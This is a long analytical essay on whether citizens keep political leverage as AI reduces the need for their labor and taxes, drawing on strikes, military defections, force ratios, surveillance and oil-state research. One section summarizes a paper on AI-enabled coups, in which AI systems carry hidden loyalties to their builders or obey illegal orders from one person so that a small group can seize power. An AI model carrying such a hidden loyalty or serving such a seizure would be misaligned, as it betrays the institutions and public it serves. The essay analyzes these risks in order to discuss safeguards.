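Suppose the plant's 500 operators threaten to strike unless it pays $10,000 a year to each of the 49,500 people it no longer employs. This would cost $495 million a year, or about ten days' earnings, and a long strike would cost far more. But the plant could offer each operator an extra $500,000 a year to drop the demand, at about half the cost of meeting it. The operators would have to turn down that offer to help people they no longer work with.

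The Samsung dispute ended with this kind of division even inside the company. The largest union lost about 18,000 members after the deal, according to Tech Times' *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses* (2026). Only 21 percent of voters in a smaller union for employees outside the chip business supported the deal. Other unions responded by demanding large bonuses for their own members. Hyundai's union also insisted that no robot enter the company's factories without the union's agreement, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026).

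The public got comparatively little from the deal itself. Samsung promised a fund of 5 trillion won over five years for small suppliers, victims of industrial accidents, education and other causes, while the chip workers' special bonus could approach 30 trillion won in a single year. In the same month, a presidential adviser, not the union, suggested paying citizens a dividend from the AI boom. Gioino reports that share prices fell sharply and that the adviser then said he meant only extra revenue from existing taxes. The public's largest share of the boom was probably the tax on Samsung's and SK hynix's profits, which could exceed 100 trillion won and which the state could collect without a strike.

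Essential workers have sometimes won much more for others. Silver credits labor movements in Spain, Brazil, South Africa and South Korea with an important part in the spread of democracy in the late 20th century. Iran's oil workers demanded an end to martial law and the release of political prisoners as well as better pay. They helped overthrow a dictatorship, though the government that followed soon suppressed their independent councils.

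These workers wanted things that an employer could not give to them alone. A government cannot end martial law only for oil workers, whereas a company can easily limit a bonus to its memory division. Many of the workers also belonged to broad movements and lived in the same conditions as the people they helped. Small groups of highly paid operators would have less in common with the public and might side with the owners. They would be most likely to act for everyone if they belonged to unions or parties that included people outside their workplace.

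The law often makes it difficult for workers to strike on behalf of others. The United States has prohibited most strikes in support of workers at other companies since 1947, and Britain banned the last legal forms of solidarity strike in 1990. In 1984, San Francisco dockworkers refused to unload South African cargo for 11 days to protest apartheid, until a court order stopped them. South Korean opposition lawmakers now want to restrict labor disputes to working conditions, which would make it harder to strike over anything the wider public might want.

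Sweden allows solidarity strikes. When Tesla would not sign a collective agreement for its mechanics there in 2023, dockworkers refused to unload its cars and postal workers stopped delivering its license plates. Two years later, Tesla still had not signed. Even where the law lets essential workers strike in support of others, the company may not depend on them enough to give in. Unlike in Sweden, a union of AI operators in the US or Britain could legally use most of its leverage only to bargain with its own employer, usually about its members' own pay and conditions.

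## How many willing people a government needs to use force

A court can order essential workers to stay at their posts, as South Korean courts did at Samsung, but the order has little effect unless police officers will enforce it. Governments also need willing people to make arrests, guard prisons and clear the streets. If enough of them refuse, even a ruler who controls every factory and data center can fall from power. Citizens might therefore keep some leverage after their labor lost its value, because the government would still need many of them to control the rest.

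Soldiers, police or officials defect when they refuse to carry out a ruler's orders. If AI tools let a government use force with fewer people, the ruler could choose those people more carefully, and fewer could defect.

### The supporters a ruler cannot lose

*The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues, 2003) divides a country's people by their part in keeping a ruler in power. The "selectorate" is everyone with at least a formal say in who rules. The "winning coalition" is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in office. It may be nearly half of the voters in a democracy, or a few hundred officers and officials in a military dictatorship.

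A ruler can reward his coalition privately or spend money on things that benefit everyone. As in Lizzeri and Persico's argument about favors and sewers, private rewards work best when few people have to share them. With $1 billion a year, he can give $1 million each to a coalition of 1,000 people, but only $1,000 each to a coalition of a million.

The size of the coalition also affects its loyalty. People who help a challenger take power can't be sure that he will keep them on. If he picks his supporters at random, then:

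*chance of a place under the next ruler = size of winning coalition ÷ size of selectorate*

With a coalition of 1,000 and a selectorate of a million, a supporter's chance of a place under the ruler's successor is one in a thousand. If AI tools let the ruler manage with 100 supporters, he could pay each of them $10 million, and their chance of a place would fall to one in ten thousand. They would have ten times as much to lose and be less likely to get it back.

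This assumes that any supporter can replace any other. If the 100 are the only people who know how to run the government's surveillance and weapons, a challenger will need them too, so they can change sides at little risk. Roman emperors had this problem with the Praetorian Guard, which in 193 AD murdered the emperor Pertinax and sold the throne to the highest bidder. The guards used their leverage for their own benefit, much as Samsung's chip workers did.

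### Manila, Leipzig and Beijing

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), they report that 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. They think nonviolent campaigns do better largely because more people join them, which makes defections more likely. However, soldiers may also desert a government because they see it is about to lose, so some defections could be a result of a campaign's coming success rather than a cause of it.

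The Philippines is the classic case. In February 1986, after President Ferdinand Marcos claimed victory in a fraudulent election, his defense minister and a senior general rebelled and barricaded themselves in two military camps in Manila with a few hundred soldiers. Marcos had more than enough troops to crush them. But a Catholic cardinal called on people to protect the rebels, and huge crowds filled the avenue between the camps. Marines in armored vehicles stopped rather than drive over people kneeling in prayer. The next day, a helicopter unit landed at the rebel camp and changed sides. A marine colonel ordered to shell the camp kept replying that he was still getting his guns into position. Marcos fled on February 25, four days into the revolt.

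On October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government in Leipzig, where about 8,000 police, soldiers and militiamen were waiting for them. Some militiamen had already refused to turn up. The party's acting leader in the city phoned Berlin for instructions, got no clear answer in time and let the march go ahead, so nobody had to disobey an order to shoot. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. The authorities had enough weapons to stop the march, but they doubted that their men would use them, and nobody wanted to be responsible for trying.

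Four months earlier, the Chinese army had obeyed its orders. When the government declared martial law in May 1989, crowds blocked the troops' way into Beijing, and Xu Qinxian, the general who commanded the 38th Army, refused to lead his men against the protesters. He went to prison. The government brought in roughly 200,000 soldiers from units across the country, and on the night of June 3 they shot their way to Tiananmen Square, killing at least several hundred people. The 38th Army took a leading part in the violence under another commander.

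In *How Armies Respond to Revolutions and Why* (2016), Zoltan Barany considers the army's response the most important factor in whether a revolution succeeds. He thinks this response depends on many things, including how well the ruler has treated the army, whether soldiers share a religion or ethnic group with the protesters, and whether the soldiers are volunteers or conscripts, who tend to be closer to the public. Even without AI, the Middle Eastern governments that James Quinlivan described in *Coup-Proofing* (1999) were trying to depend on fewer and more loyal people. They gave key posts to relatives and members of their own communities, and built separate forces to watch the regular army.

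### One refusal in a hundred

Simple arithmetic suggests that the number of people matters a great deal. If each of *n* people independently refuses an order with a probability of 1 percent, then:

*chance that nobody refuses = 0.99^n*

If each person independently has a 1 percent chance of refusing an order, the chance that nobody refuses is 90 percent for ten people, 37 percent for 100, and less than one in 20,000 for 1,000. A ruler who cuts the number of people involved from 100 to ten is therefore much less likely to meet any refusal.

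But one refusal rarely stops an operation, and General Xu's didn't. If people decided independently, mass refusals would almost never happen. In a group of 100, the chance that ten or more refused would be less than one in ten million, so independent decisions can't explain the mass refusal in Manila.

Real refusals come together because soldiers face the same situation and watch each other. Suppose that nine orders out of ten look legitimate to everyone and nobody refuses them. The tenth looks like a crime, and each person refuses it with a probability of 10 percent. The average refusal rate is still 1 percent, but the results are very different:

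| | 10 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| **Each person decides independently** | | |
| Nobody refuses | 90% | 37% |
| At least a tenth refuse | 10% | Less than 1 in 10 million |
| **Everyone reacts to the same order** | | |
| Nobody refuses | 93% | 90% |
| At least a tenth refuse | 7% | 5% |

When refusals are linked, most orders are carried out without trouble, but sometimes many members of a large group refuse together. The size of the group also matters much less, so a group of ten is about as likely as a group of 100 to have a tenth of its members refuse.

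Soldiers also influence each other, so the outcome can depend on very few people. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave an example in 1978 about a crowd deciding whether to riot, and it applies equally well to troops. Suppose that one of 100 soldiers will refuse whatever the others do, another will refuse once one person has, another once two people have, and so on. All 100 end up refusing. But if the soldier who was waiting for one refusal is replaced by someone who waits for two, the first soldier refuses alone and the other 99 obey, even though the two groups have almost identical opinions.

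A ruler can therefore prevent a mass refusal by removing a few likely rebels, or by keeping soldiers from finding out what their colleagues are doing. Both are easier with a small force. Suppose that 2 percent of an army of 100,000 would obey any order. That is 2,000 people, which is plenty if the ruler needs 400 drone operators but far too few if he needs 11,000 people on the streets. He would also have to identify them, and AI that reads soldiers' messages could help. This ability to select people is a better reason to worry about small forces than calculations that assume each soldier decides independently whether to refuse.

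### Twenty for every thousand residents

To estimate how many people a government needs, Quinlivan (1995), in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, collected figures from past efforts to keep or restore order. He compared security forces (soldiers and police together) with the size of the population instead of the number of rebels, because most of the force has to protect and control ordinary residents. Some of his cases are shown here with the number of people that the same ratio would imply for a city of one million:

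| Case | Security personnel per 1,000 residents | For a city of one million | With half the posts remote, ten per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| American police in normal times | 2.3 | 2,300 | 1,265 |
| Punjab in India, during a Sikh insurgency | 5.7 | 5,700 | 3,135 |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | 6,600 | 3,630 |
| Malaya in 1952, and Northern Ireland | About 20 | 20,000 | 11,000 |

The last column is a thought experiment about AI tools. At the highest ratio, the city has 20,000 posts. If operators can run half of them remotely and each operator covers ten, the government needs 1,000 operators and 10,000 people on the spot. In general:

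*people needed = posts × (1 − r + r ÷ k)*

Here *r* is the share of posts that operators can run remotely, and *k* is the number of posts each of them covers. For the city with 20,000 posts, this gives:

| Share of posts run remotely | 10 posts per operator | 100 posts per operator | Lowest possible number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11,000 | 10,100 | 10,000 |
| 75% | 6,500 | 5,150 | 5,000 |
| 90% | 3,800 | 2,180 | 2,000 |

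Once each operator covers ten posts, better software for operators hardly reduces the number of people needed. As with the insurance adjusters, that number depends mainly on how much of the work still needs a person. Cameras and drones can watch a checkpoint, but somebody has to search cars, carry protesters to a van and guard the cells. Replacing those people would take capable robots, which could be autonomous or remotely controlled.

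The starting figure of 20 per 1,000 is much less certain than the arithmetic. In his 1995 article, Quinlivan reports that the British had this ratio in Malaya and Northern Ireland, and warns that his cases are suggestive and did not all end in success. He does not claim there that the ratio is necessary for success, although later accounts, including one in Small Wars Journal, say he considered it so. Belton (2003), in *Three Not-So-Easy Pieces, Cont'd*, quotes a later article in which Quinlivan used about the same ratio to calculate a force of 500,000 troops for Iraq. The American military endorsed the idea in its manuals in 2006 but had dropped such benchmarks from them by 2014.

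Other analysts reached far lower numbers. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016) reports that the US Center for Army Analysis examined 42 insurgencies and put the minimum at 2.8 soldiers per 1,000 residents, with more needed as violence increases. A US Army article cites a proposal to assign 4.1 soldiers per 1,000 residents to police duties alone, based on staffing in several large American cities.

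Most of these studies are about armies operating in foreign countries. A government facing its own people may need fewer police and soldiers, because its police know the streets and speak the language, but its forces also have relatives in the crowd. Brutality doesn't seem to be a good substitute for numbers. In Punjab, India deployed about 115,000 people even though critics accused its security forces of hundreds of disappearances and summary executions.

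A government can need cooperation from even more than 20 people per 1,000. In Malaya, the British also had a part-time Home Guard of 210,000 local people, though not all of them were armed or active at any one time. Including them would raise the ratio to nearly 60 per 1,000.

A government can manage with two or three people per 1,000 when it faces no serious opposition, but may need several times that during a revolt. In a country of 50 million, the number needed could rise from about 115,000 to a million. A ruler can send reinforcements to one rebellious city, as China did in 1989, but not to every city at once. Simultaneous protests across the country would therefore be the hardest to suppress, with or without remote operation. If half the posts were remote, the government would need 550,000 people instead of a million, which is still far too many to hand-pick.

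### How many people it takes to fly a drone

Military experience suggests that ten posts per operator is an optimistic assumption. The Los Angeles Times reported in December 2011 that the US Air Force needed about 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours, and 300 for the larger Global Hawk. An F-16 fighter needed fewer than 100 people per mission. The figures are not fully comparable, because a fighter's mission lasts hours rather than a whole day, but removing the pilot from the aircraft clearly did not remove most of the workforce. Drones still needed crews working in shifts, mechanics to service the aircraft, and analysts to watch the video.

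AI tools could reduce some parts of this work much more than others. Software can monitor hours of video and alert an analyst when something happens, but it can't yet refuel an aircraft or repair an engine.

Small drones need far fewer people, but they have not let one person do the work of ten either. In Ukraine, a team of two to four people typically operates one small attack drone at a time. One person flies it, and the others navigate, prepare the explosives or fly a second drone to observe. Amodei noted in early 2026 that most weapons used there were not fully autonomous.

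These teams are very effective for their numbers. Robert Brovdi, who took command of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces in 2025, said they made up about 2 percent of the armed forces and accounted for about a third of the targets hit. President Volodymyr Zelensky had put the armed forces at 880,000 that January, so 2 percent would be about 18,000 people. Brovdi had an interest in presenting his branch well, and other units supplied and protected his teams. Ukraine also continued to conscript tens of thousands of men a month because it still needed soldiers to hold ground.

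Ukraine's experience may overstate how many people a government would need against its own citizens, because protesters don't jam radio signals or shell drone crews. But a government usually wants to rule a city, not destroy it, and drones are much better at killing people than at making them go to work. The evidence so far suggests that remote operation lets a small force do enormous damage, but there is little evidence that a few hundred operators could govern a hostile city by themselves.

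### Why a remote operator may be easier to command

Remote operation could make defection less likely even if it saved no staff. The marines in Manila could see whom they would be killing, and the crowd could speak to them, feed them and appeal to their religion. An operator in another province has none of this contact. Neighbors are also less likely to recognize him and take revenge, and a later government is less likely to identify him.

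Operators can work in separate rooms, so they may not know whether anyone else has refused. In Granovetter's example, that would be enough to stop a refusal from spreading.

The software could also make it harder to stall. A colonel can refuse an order without admitting it by saying he is still aiming his guns, and his commander may not be able to prove that he is lying. Even a remote weapon system that makes no decisions can record when the weapon was ready, what its camera showed and how long the operator waited. If the operator hesitates, the system can alert a supervisor, who hands the controls to somebody else.

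People who operate weapons from a distance may still disobey orders. Some American drone operators have described being deeply disturbed by what they saw on their screens, often after watching the same people for days. Operators also depend on technicians and on the people who run power stations and communications networks, who could defect too. But their refusal would usually take longer to have an effect than a soldier's refusal to fire.

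### Stopping the protest before it starts

A government that can keep crowds from gathering may never have to rely on soldiers being willing to shoot. Facial recognition is the best-studied AI tool that might do this. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined data on protests in China with local governments' contracts for facial recognition. They found that local authorities bought more of the technology after unrest in their area, and that these purchases then reduced protest.

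The second finding is difficult to establish, because areas that buy cameras may differ from others in many ways. More people protest in good weather, so Beraja and colleagues compared how much good weather increased unrest in places where the police had bought more or less of the technology. The increase was smaller where they had bought more. Local authorities may have introduced other controls at the same time, so the cameras may not explain the whole difference.

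Facial recognition counts as a tool here because it identifies a face and a police officer decides what to do. A camera network can let police forces hire fewer officers by replacing patrols, but it can also produce more suspects than the existing officers have time to visit. Either way, fewer large protests would leave the government less dependent on the extra forces it needs in a crisis. It could stay closer to the bottom of Quinlivan's range, with 2,300 people in a city of one million instead of 20,000.

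Amodei expects much more powerful surveillance, and imagines AI that reads the world's electronic communications, lists everyone who disagrees with the government and finds pockets of disloyalty before they grow. He also points out that it would probably be constitutional for the US government to record conversations in public places on a massive scale. Until now nobody could have sorted through so many recordings, but AI could transcribe and cross-reference them. The system wouldn't need to act on its own, because a few thousand officers could act on the list it produced each morning.

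The same system could watch those officers. East Germany's leaders could not be sure what their militiamen would do in October 1989. A government that knew which units were unreliable could keep them at home, and might then be willing to give the order to use force, which nobody gave in Leipzig.

### Too few fingers on the button

Amodei argues that the need for human cooperation limits how repressive today's autocracies can be, because people often refuse to go beyond a certain level of inhumanity. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that there could be too few "fingers on the button", so that one person or a handful could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He also worries about democracies, where laws and the norms of the people who would have to take part help keep the government from turning the army on the public. A government that needed very few people might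 get around both.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) develops this worry into an argument about how a small group could seize power. In the past, somebody planning a coup needed the help, or at least the inaction, of many soldiers and officials. Advanced AI could remove this obstacle in several ways:

- A head of state or a general could replace people with AI systems that were loyal to him personally and would not refuse illegal orders.
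- A company or an official could build a hidden loyalty into systems that other institutions, including the army, later adopted.
- A few people could have exclusive access to much better AI than anyone else, and use it to plan, persuade and hack their way to power.

According to the paper, the plotters would also not need to replace a whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the military stood aside. Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that officers in a coup mostly want to avoid fighting each other, so they join whichever side they expect to win. A small force can therefore succeed if it convinces everyone else that it has already won.

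Seizing a government can therefore take far fewer people than Quinlivan's ratios suggest, and a modest number of AI-controlled weapons might be enough to make a coup look unstoppable. To govern afterwards, the new rulers would need the existing police and officials to accept them, unless they also had machines to do those jobs.

Much of this argument depends on autonomous AI. A ban on agents would rule out an army that could act without willing humans. It would also make hidden loyalties less dangerous, because a tool with a hidden loyalty could mislead its users but could not use force itself. But the ban would not prevent exclusive access to AI tools, so a general with a brilliant AI adviser could still learn which officers were wavering, what to offer them and when to act.

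| What a ruler or plotter would gain | Remotely operated tools | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Operators who never meet the crowd | Yes | Yes |
| Early warning of protest and disloyalty | Yes | Yes |
| A force small enough to hand-pick | Perhaps, for a coup or a single operation | Yes |
| The power to act when every operator refuses | No | Yes |
| Control of a hostile city with a handful of people | No | Only with robots that can also do the physical work |

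The protection a ban gave would depend on what it counted as one decision. Suppose a government sends 1,000 armed drones over a city. If each operator controls ten drones and a person must approve every use of force, the government needs 100 operators at a time, or about 400 with shifts, and any of them can refuse. If the law requires only that a commander approve the operation as a whole, the government needs only that commander. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but sets no minimum number of people.

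Governments could set a minimum number of people who must approve the use of force. Amodei suggests that control of AI weapons might need to involve branches of government other than the executive. If five people had to approve an operation, and each independently had a 30 percent chance of refusing an illegal one, the chance that all five would approve an illegal operation would be 17 percent. If the ruler chose all five and each had only a 2 percent chance of refusing, that chance would rise to 90 percent.

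## Whether governments that do not need their citizens' taxes ignore them

A government that can control its citizens with a small force still has to pay that force, and most governments raise the money largely by taxing ordinary people. If AI tools moved income from workers to companies, governments might come to rely on a few large taxpayers instead. Oil-rich countries have been in a similar position for decades, so they are the best available test of whether rulers neglect people whose taxes they don't need.

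### What a ruler can do with oil money

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) describes several ways oil could keep a government authoritarian. The government can tax people lightly or not at all, and people who pay little tax may care less about how it spends its money. It can also buy support with public jobs and subsidies, and keep independent groups such as business associations from forming. Ross calls these three mechanisms the "rentier effect". Oil can also pay for more soldiers and police, in case people demand rights anyway. An oil industry employs few people, so a country can get rich from it without developing the educated, specialized workforce that elsewhere had some bargaining power against elites.

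Only the lower taxes follow directly from not needing citizens' money. A ruler who spends heavily to keep people quiet is not ignoring them, because he must still fear what they might do.

Ross tested the link between oil and democracy in 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, using a democracy score from 0 to 10. He adjusted for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and each country's score five years earlier. A country whose oil exports came to about 45 percent of GDP, as in Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, lost about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of farm products, which employ many more people and bring the state less money, did not.

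Oil did the most damage in poor countries. Ross calculated the effect on a country of 20 million people of finding a field that produced $10 billion of oil a year. The country would lose 0.93 points over five years if its average income were $800, but 0.16 if it were $8,000.

Ross also found that countries that raised more of their revenue from taxes on income, profits and sales became more democratic. But controlling for these taxes shrank the apparent effect of oil by only 17 percent, so they explain at most a small part of it. The effect of taxes also faded within two or three years, which suggests that people respond to a tax increase quickly or not at all. Ross's measure combined personal and corporate taxes, so it can't show whether a government funded by taxes on a few AI companies would behave like one that taxed millions of workers.

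### Following countries over time

Saudi Arabia differs from Portugal in many ways besides oil, and comparing countries can make the effects of those differences look like effects of oil. In a footnote, Ross reported that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he used "fixed effects", a method that removes every lasting difference between countries by using only the changes within each one.

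In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used data from as far back as 1800 to test whether countries became less democratic as their resource income grew. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, eight became less democratic as that income grew, 19 became more democratic, and 26 showed no clear pattern. Statistical tests on a much larger group of countries also showed no sign that oil generally harmed democracy.

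Using the same data, Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that a country can become more democratic even while oil holds it back. Suppose an oil producer's democracy score rises from 20 to 30 out of 100 while similar countries without oil go from 20 to 50. The oil producer has improved, but it is now 20 points behind the others. About half of Haber and Menaldo's study covered only resource-rich countries, so that half could not detect such a gap.

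Andersen and Ross also argued that the effect of oil changed in the 1970s. Until then, a handful of foreign companies kept much of the profit from developing countries' oil. Then governments nationalized the industry or forced the companies to accept new terms. By one estimate Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of the profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil became democracies more than twice as often as countries with oil, and about five times as often as the larger producers.

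This result held when Andersen and Ross used fixed effects, but oil explained only about 3 to 4.5 percent of the changes in democracy scores within the countries it affected. They also acknowledge that they can't prove nationalization was the cause.

*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 countries whose oil production peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them had become more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 points out of 100, relative to the trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell soon after the peak, while protests for democracy increased and elections became more competitive.

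| Study | What it compares | What it controls for | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross | Countries with more and less oil | Income, religion, OECD membership and earlier democracy | Lasting differences he didn't measure |
| Haber and Menaldo | Each country with its own past | Anything about a country that stays the same | An effect that exists only in some periods |
| Andersen and Ross | Each country with its own past, before and after about 1980 | The same, plus worldwide trends | Other changes around 1980 that hit oil producers differently |
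| Andersen and colleagues | Oil producers before and after peak production | Lasting differences and trends among oil producers | Other events that happened near the peak |

Studies disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil on several measures of democracy. But Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of many studies and found that countries with more oil tend to be less democratic, though this varies a lot between regions and political systems. Oil money has probably helped many authoritarian governments survive since the 1970s. It is harder to say how much of this is because they didn't need taxes, and how much is because they could pay their supporters and police.

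### Norway and Oman

Norway had been a stable democracy for more than 60 years when it discovered large amounts of oil in 1969, and it still is one. *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, by Brooks and Kurtz, summarizes research by others suggesting that oil stabilizes whatever kind of government a country already has. If wealth from AI had the same effect, it would help established democracies last, but it would also help dictatorships stay in power.

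Norway's government has oil income but has never stopped needing its citizens' taxes. In 1995, fuel exports were worth about 13 percent of Norway's GDP, compared with 38 percent of Oman's. Norwegians pay high taxes on wages and spending, and the government still gets most of its budget from outside the oil industry. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can survive a large resource income, but not that it could survive without taxpayers.

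Oman's rulers gave people public services instead of political power. Sultan Qaboos overthrew his father in 1970, during a rebellion in the southern province of Dhofar, and used oil money to build schools and hospitals. Child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Omanis now elect one chamber of an advisory parliament, but the sultan appoints the government and voters can't remove him.

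Oil-rich rulers don't always spend money on their citizens. Equatorial Guinea had about as much resource income per person as Oman, but 109 of every 1,000 children there were still dying in 2010. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog think rulers share more of the money when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's did. If they are right, Omanis had leverage because they might revolt, even though the sultan didn't need their taxes. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of why elites extended the vote relies on the same threat. A government with very good surveillance might not have feared a revolt.

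### Taxpayers who turn up to meetings

Historians have long argued that parliaments in England and France gained influence because kings needed their consent to raise taxes. Ross cites similar cases from the Middle East. After Kuwait and Qatar discovered oil, their rulers became less accountable to the merchants. In Jordan, pressure for political representation grew in the 1980s when foreign aid and money sent home by workers abroad declined. But he also cites John Waterbury, who found little evidence of this pattern in the region's history. Heavy taxes there had led to revolts, especially in the countryside, but not to pressure for democracy.

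Experiments give more direct evidence about how taxpayers behave. In *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), Jonathan Weigel studied a property tax campaign in randomly selected neighborhoods of Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo with 356 neighborhoods. Most residents had never paid a formal tax before the campaign. The share of residents who attended a public meeting with the government or submitted an evaluation of its work was about 5 percentage points higher in neighborhoods that collectors visited than in the others, an increase of nearly a third.

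Laura Paler reported a similar result from Indonesia in *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013). She led some people to see the local budget as coming from their own taxes and others to see it as a windfall. The first group was more willing to monitor the government and take political action against its leaders.

Both studies measured what citizens did or were willing to do, and neither shows that the government gave them more power in return. People in Kananga may also have taken part because the campaign convinced them that the government had money and a duty to provide services. A state made rich by AI might keep its citizens interested in the budget by charging everyone a small tax, but a tax strike would not cost it very much.

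### Where the American government gets its money

The United States depends heavily on taxing work. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (2025), a RAND working paper, puts labor's share of federal revenue at 84 percent. This figure probably counts all individual income and payroll taxes as taxes on labor, since together they made up about that share in 2024. That would be too high, because individual income tax also applies to dividends, capital gains and business profits. Brookings' *Future tax policy* puts the share at about three quarters.

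The RAND scenarios differ in whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI companies can charge monopoly prices. Government revenue is most at risk if the workforce shrinks. If AI companies charge only what their product costs to supply, prices in general may fall, which would make the federal debt harder to repay.

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate how the federal budget would change over 30 years if Congress left the law broadly as it is. Without the extra growth from AI, they expect debt to rise from 101 to 175 percent of GDP. They compare four scenarios with this baseline and do not say how likely any of them is:

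| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in the number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 39% of GDP lower |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth, from work and capital | 49% of GDP lower |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | 2% | The richest fifth, from work and capital | About 49% of GDP lower |
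| Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 49% of GDP lower |

The government's finances improve in all four scenarios, but they improve more when the richest fifth of people get all the gains than when everybody shares them, because rich people pay higher tax rates. A government that cared only about its budget would therefore have no reason to prefer the scenario in which most people's incomes rise.

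AI adds twice as much to productivity growth in the last scenario as in the two before it, but debt falls no further, because Dynan and her coauthors assume that the government would collect only 15 percent of the new capital income. They put the average tax rate for the richest fifth at 25.9 percent. If high earners got part of the extra income as wages, debt would be lower by 94 percent of GDP. In several other forecasts, a shift of income toward capital would also reduce AI's benefit to the budget. Iselin and Nunn (2026), in *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, estimate that rapid growth from AI could otherwise raise federal revenue by up to 3.3 percent by 2030.

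ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, argues that labor's share of income would have to fall sharply before tax revenue fell at all. This is probably right, but revenue can rise even as the government comes to need workers less. Suppose a government takes 25 percent of labor income and 15 percent of capital income:

| | Before AI | Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario | A much larger shift |
|---|---|---|---|
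| GDP | 100 | 132 | 200 |
| Labor's share of income | 60% | 45% | 10% |
| Tax from labor | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| Tax from capital | 6 | 11 | 27 |
| Total revenue | 21 | 26 | 32 |
| Share of revenue that comes from labor | 71% | 58% | 16% |

In the last column, revenue is about 50 percent higher than before AI, but only 16 percent of it comes from labor. This could happen even if everyone still had a job, provided wages were low compared with the profits from AI tools. Refusing to pay tax on wages would then cost the government a much smaller share of its income than before AI. A strike could cost it more, because machines that need people to run them earn no taxable profit while those people are away. As long as production requires many operators, the government depends on them, even if most of its revenue comes from their employers.

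People don't automatically lose their political rights when they pay less tax. The poorer half of American taxpayers pay only about 3 percent of federal income tax, although they pay a larger share of payroll taxes, and their votes count the same as anyone else's. But a government that relied on a few AI companies for most of its revenue would have a strong reason to listen to those companies. They could threaten to invest elsewhere if it raised their taxes to pay for something voters wanted.

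### Whether companies need ordinary customers

Companies need customers, but this gives each company very little reason to pay people more, even if most people would otherwise have little to spend. Suppose a company gives each of its 1,000 workers a raise of $1,000 a year, and they spend 1 percent of it on the company's products. The raises cost $1 million and bring in $10,000 of sales. Companies as a group might be better off if they all paid higher wages, but each would do better still if only the others did.

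An economy can also do without mass consumption to some extent. Moody's Analytics estimated in 2025 that the richest tenth of American households accounted for about half of all consumer spending, although other economists think this is too high. Companies can also sell to governments and each other. A business that makes chips for data centers does not need shoppers, as long as someone will pay for what the data centers do.

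However, rich people save a larger share of their income. If owners spent half of what they earned and workers spent 95 percent, every $1 million that moved from workers to owners would reduce consumer spending by $450,000. Investment in new machines might or might not make up for this. Dynan and colleagues warn that when capital gets all the gains, demand could fall short of what the economy can produce, even outside recessions. The government would then have a reason to give people money to spend, whether or not it needed them as workers. That might keep incomes up, but the government could set the amount and the conditions.

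Boycotts can turn spending into leverage. Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, most of whom could not vote, refused to ride the city's segregated buses for 381 days in 1955 and 1956. They made up about three quarters of the passengers, so the bus company lost much of its income. But the city did not give in until the Supreme Court ruled against it.

When California grape pickers went on strike in 1965, growers brought in replacements, so the strikers had little leverage of their own. Their union then persuaded shoppers across the United States to stop buying grapes, and by 1970 most of the growers had signed contracts. People whose labor AI tools had made replaceable could also try organizing a boycott, provided that enough sympathetic customers still had money.

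Most boycotts achieve less. The sociologist Brayden King studied American boycotts that attracted national press coverage between 1990 and 2005 and found that roughly a quarter won some concession. He thinks companies give in mainly to protect their reputations, because few boycotts do much damage to sales. Reputation matters less to a supplier of computing power whose customers are other companies than to a company that sells streaming subscriptions or soft drinks, and it hardly matters to a supplier that nobody can avoid using.

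### How AI income differs from an oilfield

Governments could seize the oil industry in the 1970s because oilfields can't be moved. But income from AI depends on companies, chips and customers in many countries. Nvidia designs chips in California, and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan with machines from the Netherlands. A government that seized a data center would own chips that lose value every year, and it might not be able to buy new ones or get the latest models.

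Most countries are therefore more like the oil producers of the 1950s, when foreign companies kept much of the profit. Andersen and Ross found no strong evidence that oil held back democracy in that period. A country that imported AI tools could lose tax revenue from wages without gaining much from AI profits. Its government would still need whatever taxes its citizens could pay, so citizens might keep some leverage but have much worse public services. The comparison with oil states fits the United States and China better, because they have large AI companies to tax.

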